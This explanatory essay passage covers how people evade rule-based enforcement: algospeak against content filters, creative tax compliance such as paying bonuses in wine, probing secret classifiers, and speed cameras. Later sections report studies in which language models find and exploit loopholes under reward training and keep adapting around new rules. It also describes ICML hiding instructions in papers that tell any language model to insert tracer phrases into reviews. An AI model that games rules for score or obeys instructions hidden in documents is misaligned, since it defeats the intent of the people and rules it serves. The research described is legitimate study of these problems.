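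Douyin says that creators are mistaken about many of the words. Its vice president, Liang Li, has said that the restrictions apply to online selling and not to ordinary users, according to Zhao. Li dismissed as a rumour the claim that people need to write *mi* (rice) when they mean money, and blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words. (Zhao's count would miss this substitution, because it replaces Chinese characters with another Chinese character.) Douyin also says it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them, which would make altering them pointless.

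A YouTube spokesperson similarly told BBC News that the company has no list of banned or restricted words and that context matters. Such denials may be true, but a classifier can learn to penalise a word without having a list. Creators who notice that videos with "suicide" in the caption do badly could therefore be right that the word is hurting them, even if they are wrong to think it is on a list.

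Zhao attributes the persistence of altered words to a lack of trust. Creators who see others penalised, or whose own view counts fluctuate without explanation, alter their words whatever the platform says. A few of the creators Klug and colleagues interviewed, however, suspected that people blamed hidden suppression when a video had just failed to attract viewers, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

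Zhao's dictionary has few terms for the subjects that Chinese censors treat most severely. It contains hardly any variants of Xi Jinping's name, for example. Zhao assumes that creators avoid these subjects because the harm from a penalty would outweigh the benefit of extra views. If so, they use algospeak mostly for subjects of moderate risk and censor themselves when the risk is high.

### Older ways of hiding a meaning

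People wrote for two audiences long before there were automated filters. In *Persecution and the Art of Writing*, the political philosopher Leo Strauss (1952) imagines a respected historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the official account of religion. The historian publishes an attack on the liberal view, which he first has to describe. His description is dull and full of quotations and technical terms, except for three or four sentences at the centre that make the liberal case more forcefully than liberals ever did. A careless reader sees only the attack, but a thoughtful young reader notices the change in style and, on rereading, finds more hints in how the historian arranged his quotations.

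Strauss thought that writers also leave mistakes as clues. He argued that if a master of writing commits a blunder that would embarrass a clever schoolboy, it is reasonable to assume that the blunder is deliberate. "Seggs" works in much the same way. Viewers know that an embryologist can spell "sex", so they look for another reason for the misspelling.

The writers Strauss describes want to reach a few careful readers without anyone else noticing, while most people who use algospeak want everyone except the machine to understand. Strauss's censor also has to prove that a writer used an ambiguous phrase on purpose, which is difficult because even great writers make mistakes. Strauss adds that this protects writers only as long as persecution follows legal procedure. An automated filter can remove a post without proving what its author intended.

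*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) uses a game-theoretic model to show when a hint is the best option. A driver stopped by a police officer is considering a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. Suppose a bribe costs $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest for bribery the equivalent of $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. If the driver says nothing, he pays $200. If he offers the money openly, his expected cost is half of $5,000 plus half of $50, or $2,525. If he wonders aloud whether they could "take care of it here", a corrupt officer takes the $50, while an honest one can't prove an attempted bribe and writes the ticket, so his expected cost is $125.

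The hint works because a corrupt officer may accept a vague offer, while an honest one needs something he can prove in court. The driver can therefore make an offer that is clear enough for the corrupt officer to accept but too vague for the honest one to act on. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer became more likely to act at the same steady rate as the offer became more explicit, a hint would never be the best choice. The driver would do better either to say nothing or to make the offer openly, depending on how many officers were honest. With these costs, he should offer openly only if fewer than about 3 percent were.

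Algospeak depends on a similar gap, because readers can understand wording that is too indirect to trigger the filter. An honest officer hesitates because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remark and a false arrest could get him into trouble. Operators likewise set a filter's threshold high because innocent users write some of the same words. *Rationales for indirect speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) describes indirect speech as a strategy for people who are unsure whether a listener is cooperative or antagonistic. The driver is in that position with a single officer, whereas someone who posts online faces both kinds of listener at once.

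The honest officer also understands the hint and is held back only by the lack of proof, whereas a filter passes "seggs" because it doesn't detect that the word means "sex". Plausible deniability therefore helps little against a filter, but it matters when a human moderator looks at the post. An expression with a common innocent meaning offers a good deal of deniability, while "seggs" offers none because nobody could pretend it meant something else. According to Pinker and colleagues, a hint can help even when nobody is fooled, because each side can remain unsure of what the other has understood.

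### How harmful groups use the same methods

Extremist groups often protect themselves by using dog whistles, which are ordinary signs with a second meaning for insiders. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, examines the comments under a TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's inauguration. By 26 January 2025 the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Some commenters used emojis, numbers and symbols to allude to neo-Nazi and white supremacist ideas, or to demean minorities.

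These signs helped the commenters avoid moderation and recognize one another. "Le dollar bean" serves both purposes for lesbian TikTok users, so a system can't distinguish a hateful code from a harmless one by its function. Some of the far-right commenters taught newcomers how to use the signs correctly. Such lessons make a code easier to learn, but moderators can read them too. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted the comments by hand and studied only one video, so they can't tell how common such codes are on TikTok.

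Posts that promote eating disorders can be harder still to detect, because their meaning may depend on a combination of signs. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, by Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), describes a video that combines an everyday image, a slow song, a one-word caption and a hashtag with a common technical meaning. Each is harmless by itself, so a program that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Together, they make the message clear to people who know the community. Blocking the hashtag would also block everyone who uses it in its technical sense.

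People who post these videos may not need many viewers to understand them. Shaveet and colleagues cite an estimate that TikTok's algorithm delivers over 4,000 percent more such videos to people with eating disorders than to people without them. If that is right, the algorithm shows the code to the viewers most likely to understand it and be harmed by it. Someone who can count on such an audience can disguise a message much more heavily than someone posting to strangers.

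Shaveet and colleagues propose a collection of annotated videos that developers could use to train better detectors. People with recent first-hand experience of the material, including people in recovery who still come across it, would explain what the signs mean, and clinicians would then judge whether the message promotes disordered eating. The project would need both groups, and the collection would need continual updates because the signs change with popular culture. Images of Korean pop stars, for instance, were less common in such videos before the early 2020s and have since spread widely. Academic studies of this material can take more than one or two years to appear, by which time the people posting it may have moved on to other signs.

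## Conduct fitted to the letter of a rule

Creators who write "seggs" have to guess what a platform's software detects. A company's lawyers have to guess less, because governments publish their tax and company law, and the lawyers can design a transaction around the exact words. McBarnet describes lawyers looking for gaps, where the words don't cover a case and the client can ask "where does it say I can't do that?", and for exemptions that the client can rearrange its affairs to fit. They also use precise definitions and thresholds. For example, if a firm must report the debts of any company in which it owns more than half the shares, it can own exactly half. McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well under detailed rules, because people can use the wording as a recipe, though regulators often complain that people exploit uncertainty in the law.

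In one of McBarnet's examples, the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, and some institutions, including university residences, found that they could avoid it by selling their boilers to a separate company. The boilers would stay in the basement. The company would buy the fuel, reclaim the VAT as a commercial enterprise, and sell the hot water to the residence. Water carried no VAT, so nobody would end up paying any. Refunding VAT to businesses and leaving water untaxed are both sensible rules, but the residences gained by combining them.

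### From shares to fine wine

Court and press reports describe more stages of the national insurance scheme that moved from shares to wine. National insurance was charged on earnings, but the regulations generally exempted payments in kind, such as board and lodging. This exemption does little harm when an employer gives a farm worker a room, since the worker can't sell it. But staff in financial firms could immediately sell the shares they were paid in, so lawmakers extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange. Anyone who read the new rule could work out that the next form of pay needed a clear price and ready buyers but no recognised exchange, and fine wine met those conditions.

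McBarnet's account stops there, but the practice continued. According to The Independent's *Loophole could mean more bonuses in gold*, the government outlawed payment in gold, diamonds, fine wines and metals such as rhodium and platinum, and some companies used antiques instead. Another article in The Independent describes a group of factories that saved about £50,000 a year by paying its workers partly in cocoa beans. Employers used similar methods to get round PAYE, under which they deduct income tax from wages. According to *EIM11906*, a page in the internal manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, some employers awarded staff oriental carpets held in customs warehouses before April 1998.

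The England and Wales High Court's *Tullett & Tokyo Forex International Ltd v Secretary of State for Social Security* (2000) describes a more elaborate version. In the early 1990s, the list of payments in kind that attracted national insurance included government bonds and life insurance policies. Three employers used both to pay bonuses and still escaped the charge. Each took out life policies on its employees, typically for a premium of about £100, and gave the employees the benefit of them. It accepted that it owed contributions on those small sums. It then bought a government bond large enough to cover the bonuses and transferred it to the insurer, and the policies rose in value to match. Most employees cashed in their policies straight away. At one firm the process took less than ten days.

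The regulations charged an employer for giving someone a life policy, but not for adding value to one the person already had. The bond went to the insurer, so the employee never received it. The government's lawyers argued that the employer had still paid it over for the employee's benefit. Mr Justice Collins held that the employee had received a more valuable policy, and that no exception covered this. He found for the employers "with very considerable reluctance" and blamed the legislation and its "piecemeal attempts to close loopholes". About £350 million was at stake in these and similar cases.

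Tax law now has a wider category, "readily convertible assets". It includes anything an employee can sell on the London Bullion Market, according to HMRC's *EIM11902*, so an employer who pays in gold bars has to operate PAYE. Even so, in 2017 International Adviser reported that an independent panel had examined another arrangement for rewarding staff in gold bullion and called it "abnormal".

### Why rare cases become common

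The American law professor David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why tax rules so often have this trouble. The argument has five steps:

1. Lawmakers write a rule for the common cases. They tolerate wrong results in rare ones, because providing for every rare case would cost more than the errors do.
2. Taxpayers can choose which case they fall into. If a rule taxes some rare transaction too lightly, they will carry it out on purpose, and it will stop being rare.
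3. Lawmakers therefore can't ignore the rare cases. They have to foresee the transactions that taxpayers might switch to and write a rule for each.
4. Under a standard, officials and courts need to decide only the cases that actually arise. If 1,000 transactions are possible and people carry out 10 of them, a rule has to settle 1,000 cases and a standard only 10.
5. Each new rule can also interact with every existing rule, so the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of rules.

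Weisbach concludes that when taxpayers behave strategically, rules are likely to end up more complicated than a standard with the same aim. A drafter who wants no surprises has to consider how each pair of rules interacts, and while ten rules form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950.

Weisbach's main example is the "mixing bowl" partnership. American law generally lets people put property into a partnership, and take property out, without immediately paying tax. This suits the common case of people pooling property to run a business. But suppose Ann has land that she bought for $20,000 and that is now worth $100,000, and Ben has shares with the same purchase price and current value. If they swap directly, each has a taxable gain of $80,000. If they instead contribute their property to a partnership, which later gives the shares to Ann and the land to Ben, they have made the same swap without an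 immediate tax bill. Before anyone thought of this, partners had little reason to leave with each other's property, so a rule that ignored the possibility cost the government almost nothing. Congress eventually passed rules that tax such exchanges if they happen within a fixed period, now seven years, so partners who can wait longer know how long they need to wait to avoid those rules.

The life insurance scheme fits the argument just as well. Outside such a scheme, hardly anyone would add a government bond to a £100 life policy days before cashing it in, so the regulations' drafters had no reason to mention it. Once advisers had worked out the method, employers could use standard-form documents to apply it to many staff.

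The legal scholar Louis Kaplow had earlier made an economic case for rules in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares the cost of working out a law's content before people act with the cost of doing so afterwards. With a rule, lawmakers bear that cost once, in advance. Under a standard, people and courts have to work out what the law requires again and again, so a rule is cheaper overall if the conduct is frequent enough.

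Suppose it costs £10,000 to settle how the law should treat one kind of case. With Weisbach's numbers, a rule that covers 1,000 cases costs £10 million. A standard costs only £100,000 for the 10 cases that arise, but each person it governs spends an extra £5 working out what it means for them. The standard therefore costs £600,000 in total if it governs 100,000 people, much less than the rule, but £50.1 million if it governs 10 million people, which is more than the rule.

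On this calculation, rules seem well suited to income tax because millions of people pay it every year, but the calculation assumes that the 1,000 cases stay the same after lawmakers have settled them. If tax advisers respond to the rule by devising another 1,000, lawmakers have to spend the £10 million again. Kaplow's argument is therefore most convincing for the parts of a tax code that cover conduct people repeat in much the same form, such as drawing a monthly salary, and Weisbach's for the parts that cover conduct people can redesign.

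Weisbach may also overstate how long a standard stays flexible. In British law, a company was resident for tax purposes where its "central management and control" was, which sounds like a standard. Picciotto describes how the courts made it more specific. In 1906 the House of Lords held that the De Beers mining company was resident in Britain, although its mines and head office were in South Africa, because the directors exercised real control at their meetings in London. After that, a company that wanted to be resident elsewhere knew it had to move the directors' control there. In 1967 the British broadcaster David Frost set up a partnership with a Bahamian company to handle his television and film interests outside Britain. The tax authority called the company a sham, but the courts disagreed because it was managed and controlled in the Bahamas. Each case a court decides under a standard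 can show the next taxpayer what to do, so some of the saving that Weisbach expects from standards will disappear as precedents accumulate.

### Which rules have this problem

Weisbach does not think that every crude rule makes rare cases more common, and gives missed filing deadlines as a likely exception. A deadline that allows no excuses is crude because it penalises a taxpayer who was in hospital in the same way as one who forgot. But taxpayers gain nothing by missing a deadline because they are in hospital, so there is no reason to expect more such cases just because the rule ignores them.

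Airlines sometimes charge less for a ticket with a connection than for a ticket that ends at the connecting city. A traveller who wants to go only to the connecting city can buy the cheaper ticket and skip the second flight. This is called hidden-city ticketing, and people who do it take only hand luggage, because the airline would send a checked bag on to the final destination. Passengers who missed the second flight used to be people who had been delayed or fallen ill. Some now miss it on purpose, and airlines have added terms that require passengers to use every flight in order.

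A deadline that is too strict harms the person it misjudges, who will try to avoid being in that position, whereas the airline's pricing rewards the traveller. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to worry about strategic behaviour when a rule is too lenient in a rare case than when it is too harsh. A rule that is too harsh still does harm, as with the nurse whose post about fentanyl disappears.

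People exploit a rule's leniency only if they want what it wrongly allows and can reach the lenient case without giving up much. A limit of 50 km/h is too lenient on an icy night, but few drivers want to do 50 on ice. Bankers accepted bonuses in wine because they could sell it at once, and they would not have accepted cocoa beans if they had been stuck with them. When wine no longer worked, there were many other things with a market price, whereas it is much harder to find a substitute for driving fast. A rule that has to name each form of payment will always miss some.

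It also matters whether one person's method works for others. Few people can copy a family that avoids a tax because of a peculiarity in a grandfather's will. But an adviser can sell a standard-form scheme to any employer, and a traveller can explain hidden-city ticketing to a stranger in two sentences. By these tests, the filter that looks for the word "fentanyl" is more vulnerable than most tax rules, because a dealer can change a word without spending anything, has an almost unlimited supply of alternatives, and needs customers to learn them.

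### What automation changes

Automated enforcement makes literal breaches easy to detect. A payroll program that compared every payment in the country with the list of assets that attract national insurance would immediately catch a firm that paid undeclared bonuses in listed shares, which an inspector might have taken years to find. It would find nothing wrong with a firm that paid in unlisted wine. Better detection makes breaking the rule riskier without making it harder to avoid, so some firms that would have taken their chances with an inspector will now pay a lawyer to find a way around the rule. Automation also strengthens Kaplow's case for precise rules, because a program can easily apply one millions of times. Operators may then write more rules of this kind, which are easier to avoid.

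Until recently, the price of expert advice limited how many people could fit their conduct to the letter of a rule. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) note in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that many specialist American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. The researchers turned 36 known tax strategies, most from the American tax authority's public list of abusive transactions, into step-by-step instructions. Each set of instructions took an expert at least nine hours to write and verify.

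Software can now do some of the work of finding loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a method that translates tax law into a formal language and uses a planning program to search the transactions the law permits. An unusually profitable sequence of transactions may indicate a loophole, which lawmakers could then close before anyone uses it. But translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes a great deal of effort.

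Language models can work from the legal text itself. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models the relevant law, the client's circumstances and the client's goals for each of the 36 strategies, and asked for a plan. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Both models date from 2024, so current ones probably do better. One of the 11 plans seems to have been new. The same researchers predicted in 2022 that AI would be able to produce tax strategies from the legal texts alone, and TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) carries their announcement that this had happened.

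The new strategy uses a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses to its investors. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of investments designed so that one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose one goes up by $100 and the other down by $100, and the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund. The fund sells the losing investment, which gives the taxpayer a loss of $90. The other investors then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10 percent. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning investment, and the taxpayer's part of the gain is $10. The taxpayer can report a net loss of $80 even though the fund has lost nothing. Congress had restricted using straddles to create artificial losses, but the restrictions don't stop this version because the fund sells both investments in one year. The model had found one of Weisbach's interactions, between the rules on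 straddles and the rules on trust funds.

The models were much worse at recognising a bad plan. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the plan would certainly fail, and asked three newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. The models accepted between 12 and 20 of the 36. This is probably a bigger problem for a tax authority, which would have to sort through false alarms, than for a taxpayer, who needs only one good idea and can pay a lawyer to check it. Even a strategy that a court would reject can escape penalties in the United States if the taxpayer discloses it and it has a "reasonable basis" in the law.

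A model may also find loopholes without being asked. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, most of them outside tax. For 32 of these they took real rules, such as an airline's conditions or the law on drug patents, and removed the amendments that had later closed loopholes. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half of them in invented worlds. A language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans, and a second model worked out what each plan would achieve. Training rewarded the plans that scored best. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and the training continued.

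On average, the trained model found 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Training accounts for only part of this result, since the researchers found 54 percent by collecting many plans from the untrained model. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better, with 61 percent against 52. The model could have read about some of the real loopholes, because they are publicly documented, but that can't explain its success in the invented worlds.

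When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. Adding new rules often failed too. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the model adapted its plans to the wording of each added rule and kept the underlying scheme, much as the banks did when they replaced shares with wine. Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but hardly ever when asked to get the best score under the rules. These results all come from simulations that one language model ran and scored, and Liu and colleagues present them as evidence of a mechanism rather than an estimate of real damage.

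Lawmakers could use the same method to test a rule before it takes effect. American law can delay a generic drug for 30 months when the patent holder sues. Companies used to obtain several delays in a row, until a 2003 statute allowed only one. The first rule the simulation added to the drug patent system was the same limit, and later ones matched restrictions that Congress has debated but not passed. A lawmaker with such a tool could foresee many more of Weisbach's 1,000 cases, though each correction would need testing too, because it might open another loophole. Taxpayers can run the same tests on the published law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 strategies to researchers at the American tax authority but have published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who would use them to help taxpayers.

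## Probing an enforcer, and whether secrecy prevents it

People who face a content filter or a credit-scoring program usually can't look up its criteria the way they could look up a tax law, so they work them out from its decisions. They try things, alone or together, and note what gets through. Operators often respond by keeping the criteria secret. This slows the probing, but it can also stop honest people from learning what they have to do.

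### How people find a hidden limit

Suppose a machine at an airport gate rejects any bag above a secret weight, and a traveller knows only that the limit is between 0 and 10.24 kg. She tries a bag of 5.12 kg. If the machine accepts it, the limit is in the upper half; otherwise, it is in the lower half. She then tries the midpoint of that half, and repeats the process. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 10 grams.

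Few real enforcers are this easy to probe, partly because some give inconsistent answers. If the machine is wrong at random one time in ten, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35 percent, and one early mistake makes the traveller search the wrong half of the range. She could try each weight five times and take the majority answer, which raises her chance to about 92 percent but takes 50 trials.

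Slow answers delay probing because each trial depends on the result of the last. If a court takes two years to rule on a scheme, ten trials take twenty years. A crowd can avoid the wait by running its trials at the same time. If 1,023 travellers brought bags, each 10 grams heavier than the next, and compared results, they would find the weight limit in a single round.

Most enforcers also check more than one feature. If the machine had ten separate limits, for weight, length and so on, the traveller could find them one at a time in about 100 trials. But a trained classifier combines features, so the effect of one can depend on all the others. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, far too many to try. However, an evader needs only one combination that gets through, not a map of the whole boundary. A drug dealer, for example, can use a wording that works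 without knowing why it does.

People learn more from comparing cases that are nearly identical. The child in Techdirt's story changed only one word before the detector's score fell to zero, so the change almost certainly caused the drop. Comparing posts by different people is rarely as informative, because their accounts may also differ in age, followers or past violations.

Pooling experience gives people more cases to compare. Uber drivers used online communities to form coalitions and game the company's software, according to research by Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues (quoted in Cofone and Strandburg, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, 2026). Uber found some of the loopholes and kept updating the system. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project asked the public to donate data so that it could reverse-engineer the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm (Ghalme, Nair and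 colleagues, *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, 2021).

Researchers call people's beliefs about such systems folk theories, and many of these theories are wrong. Ghalme and colleagues show how a small sample can mislead someone. They simulated applicants on Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, using real loan requests and the site's own social network. Each applicant guessed the lender's rule from what had happened to people up to two connections away. One applicant would have got a loan if she had reported her true details. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she guessed the rule wrongly, changed her details to fit her guess, and was refused. Another could have qualified with a small change, but she had few contacts to learn from, wrongly concluded that the change wasn't worth making, and didn't try.

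Wrong theories about what an enforcer penalizes can last because people rarely test them. Someone who always writes "seggs" would have to risk a penalty to find out whether "sex" would be treated the same, while an unnecessary misspelling does little harm. Commercial word checkers can spread the same mistakes to all their customers.

### Speed cameras

Drivers don't have to probe for the location of speed cameras because the authorities announce it. Britain has painted its fixed cameras bright yellow since 2002 and puts up warning signs less than a kilometre away. Drivers tend to slow down before the camera and speed up again after it, which road researchers call the kangaroo effect.

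In *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, Tang (2017) measured how far the benefit of a camera extends, using data on more than 2,500 fixed cameras in England, Scotland and Wales. Because the authorities choose sites with many crashes, Tang compared sites that had just received a camera with similar sites that received one later, rather than with ordinary roads. Cameras cut accidents by 17 to 39 percent and deaths by 58 to 68 percent, depending on the statistical model. But the effect was concentrated within about 500 metres of the camera, and Tang found only suggestive evidence that collisions, injuries and deaths increased beyond 1.5 kilometres. The cameras are still very useful because they stand on dangerous stretches of road, where slowing down matters most. Tang estimates that another 1,000 of them would save about 190 lives a year.

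Some drivers brake sharply when they see a camera. Auto Express' *Fixed speed cameras blamed for dangerous braking blackspots* reports figures from Wunelli, a company that collects driving data. Hard braking was on average six times more likely just before a camera, and up to 11 times as likely at some sites. The cameras may not cause all of this braking, since a bend or junction that causes crashes also makes people brake.

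Average-speed cameras cover the road between one camera and the next. They record when a car passes two points and calculate its average speed from the time in between. If the limit is 50 km/h and the cameras are 10 kilometres apart, a car must take at least 12 minutes to stay within the limit. A driver who does 80 km/h for the first half covers it in 3 minutes 45 seconds, so she must take at least 8 minutes 15 seconds over the second half, which means averaging about 36 km/h. Speeding saves her no time, at least until she has passed the last camera.

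*How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, compares two reviews that each combined many studies. Speed cameras reduced all crashes by 19 percent and serious and fatal ones by 21 percent, while average-speed checks reduced them by 30 and 56 percent. The reviews cover different studies, and probably different kinds of road, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with evasion. But the larger reductions are what one would expect if drivers can't evade average-speed checks by slowing down for a few seconds.

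The authorities can also hide the cameras. New Zealand tried this on 100 km/h roads in one of its four police regions from mid-1997, while the rest of the country kept highly visible cameras. Keall, Povey and Frith (2001), in *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme*, found that visible cameras mainly affected the signposted areas where they operated. In the trial region, speeds, crashes and casualties fell further, and did so on 100 km/h roads generally. Drivers there also received about four times as many speeding tickets, so the trial can't separate the effect of not knowing where the cameras were from the effect of being fined more often.

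### The argument for secrecy

New Zealand hid the cameras but not the speed limit, and it told the public that hidden cameras existed. Many operators go further and hide the criteria themselves, arguing that people can't adapt their conduct to a test they don't know. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples of this argument from police forces, banks, insurers and tax authorities. The American tax authority, for instance, scores tax returns to help it decide which to audit. It keeps the formula secret and won't tell people their own scores. Judges have accepted that taxpayers who knew their scores could find ways to lower them and avoid an audit.

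The argument for secrecy has merit. If the authority announced that it audited only restaurants, every other business could cheat more safely. The legal scholar William Stuntz thought it "deeply crazy" to publicly debate how to catch terrorists, who would be listening. But secrecy also has drawbacks, and it doesn't always prevent gaming.

### What secrecy costs

Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. In one, he writes a legal code but keeps it secret, and his subjects object to having their cases decided by rules they cannot know. Fuller thought that a system that kept all its rules secret would not be a legal system at all. He knew that most people never read statutes, but he argued that publication lets the public criticise the rules and check whether officials follow them.

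A speed limit passes this test even if the police don't say where they will be on Friday night. A platform that publishes its policy but hides how its filter works is in a weaker position, because the filter may penalise things that the policy allows. If the filter removes the nurse's warning about fentanyl, she can't find out which unpublished rule she broke, even though she followed the published policy. Fuller was writing about states, and a private company may owe its users less than a state owes its citizens. But his reasons for publishing rules apply to any enforcer that might depart from its own rules.

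Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming much less often than operators claim. In their 2026 article they list four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The features that the system measures are an imperfect guide to what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. People can change the features that the disclosure reveals.
3. Changing them costs less than the better decision is worth.
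4. The change improves a person's result without making the person any more deserving of it.

The 2019 article gives examples that fail one condition or another. An employer who wants someone to stack high shelves may prefer tall applicants, but a short applicant who learns this can't become taller. A drug smuggler who hears that the police look for last-minute tickets bought with cash could book early with a credit card, but using a card may put the smuggler's name in the records. People who learn that lenders reward prompt payment may start paying on time, which makes them better borrowers.

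Cofone and Strandburg also point out that a complex system is hard to game even when people know which features it uses, because they would have to change many features together in the right proportions. A bank can therefore list the features without publishing the weight it gives to each. They consider scattered enforcement, such as checkpoints, easy to game because anyone who knows where the checkpoints are can avoid them.

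The argument is strongest for decisions about loans and jobs, where the important features are hard to change. It is weaker for content moderation, where the filter that looks for "fentanyl" meets all four conditions. Complexity also protects a text filter less, because an evader needs only one wording that gets through.

Secrecy can also protect the operator from criticism. An operator that relies on poor measures has good reason to fear gaming, and the secrecy that prevents gaming also hides how poor the measures are. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want operators to disclose their error rates, including how these differ between groups of people. Nobody can use an error rate to evade a filter. If the rates looked bad, a regulator could demand more information and have sensitive details sent to an auditor instead of the public.

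Hiding a rule can even make the institution's own decisions worse. Suppose that everyone with a true score of 60 or more will repay a loan, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. If a bank accepted scores of 60, it would lend to people whose true score was 50, so it sets the bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

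Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants guess that it is 69. Those who truly score between 60 and 69 raise their scores only to 69, and those between 69 and 70 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank refuses all of them, so a guess one point too low shuts out every good applicant below 70. A guess one point too high does less harm, because only people between 60 and 61 think the bar is out of reach and give up.

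Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. They write *f* for the institution's rule, *f̂* for the rule that people think it uses, and err for the share of people the institution misjudges:

*price of opacity* = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

The first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is the rate when they know the rule. In the Prosper simulation, the first exceeded the second by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen only a few decisions, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

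Secrecy can also help the institution, and Ghalme and colleagues construct an example. Their main results assume that the institution raises its bar as if everyone knew the rule, then hides the rule. A bank that could predict people's guesses about the rule would set a different bar and might lose much less, but they think few institutions could do this.

People can also guess the current rule from earlier versions, as students do when they look up last year's admission cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, prove that hiding the current rule can then increase a decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes, sometimes by a factor of about 1/(1 − *γ*). Here *γ* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when people give more weight to older rules. If *γ* is 0.9, the factor is about 10. Real institutions may do much better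 than the worst case, but the proof shows that secrecy isn't always safer.

Secrecy also affects some people more than others. A dealer who posts every day, or a driver in a busy online group, soon sees enough decisions to make a good guess at the rule, while someone who applies for one loan and knows few other borrowers does not. Partial disclosure may reduce this difference. In the model of *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups is often smallest when the institution reveals only part of its rule, provided people account for their own uncertainty.

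### Random checks

An institution can publish its rule and hide only whom it will check, and when. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a lender that announces how often it verifies applicants' claims. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to the applicant and the penalty for a detected lie is 1, so a liar who gets caught loses both the loan and the penalty, ending up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. The applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or lie by inventing assets, which costs 0.2. If the lender detects 5 percent of lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she lies. At 40 percent, it costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so she earns the credential. She switches at 20 percent, where both options cost 0.6.

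Checking more than this has no further benefit in the example, and it harms honest applicants, because checks sometimes accuse the wrong person. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an institution should check just enough to make lying unattractive. It could get the same deterrence from fewer checks and a harsher penalty, because applicants respond only to the frequency of checks multiplied by the size of the penalty. A lender that doesn't suffer when it accuses honest people will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare will prefer frequent checks and mild penalties.

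Random checks also make probing less informative. If the police stop one car in 20, a driver who speeds past ten times has a 60 percent chance of never having been stopped, so she learns very little from ten successes. She may still conclude that nobody is checking, which is a good reason to publicise the checks, as New Zealand did. *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (2026) suggests combining visible patrols, which slow drivers down locally, with inconspicuous ones, which have a wider effect.

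Checks deter evasion only if they catch what the routine test missed. A bank statement shows whether an applicant's assets exist, and a teacher can ask a student to explain an essay. But if a platform runs a random sample of posts through the same filter again, the filter will still pass "got the blues in". A person or a better system needs to review the sample, which is practical because the sample is small.

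Another possibility is to make the rule itself random. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider an institution that picks one of several classifiers at random for each decision. The best random mixture is at least as accurate as the best single classifier, because the institution can choose that classifier every time. It is more accurate if the best single classifier makes mistakes and there is another, equally good one that people can't fool with the same changes. They then have to guess which one they will face. The drawback is that two people who behave identically may get different decisions. With random checks, some people face more scrutiny than others, but the same rule applies to everyone.

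### A concealed test of reviewers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced a rule for reviewers but kept its test for violations secret. Researchers who submit papers to such conferences also review each other's work, and some had been getting language models to write their reviews. ICML assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One let them use a language model to help them understand a paper and polish the review, and the other banned language models. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

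*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers tested whether reviewers kept to the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. Someone reading the paper normally would not see the instruction. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both phrases by accident.

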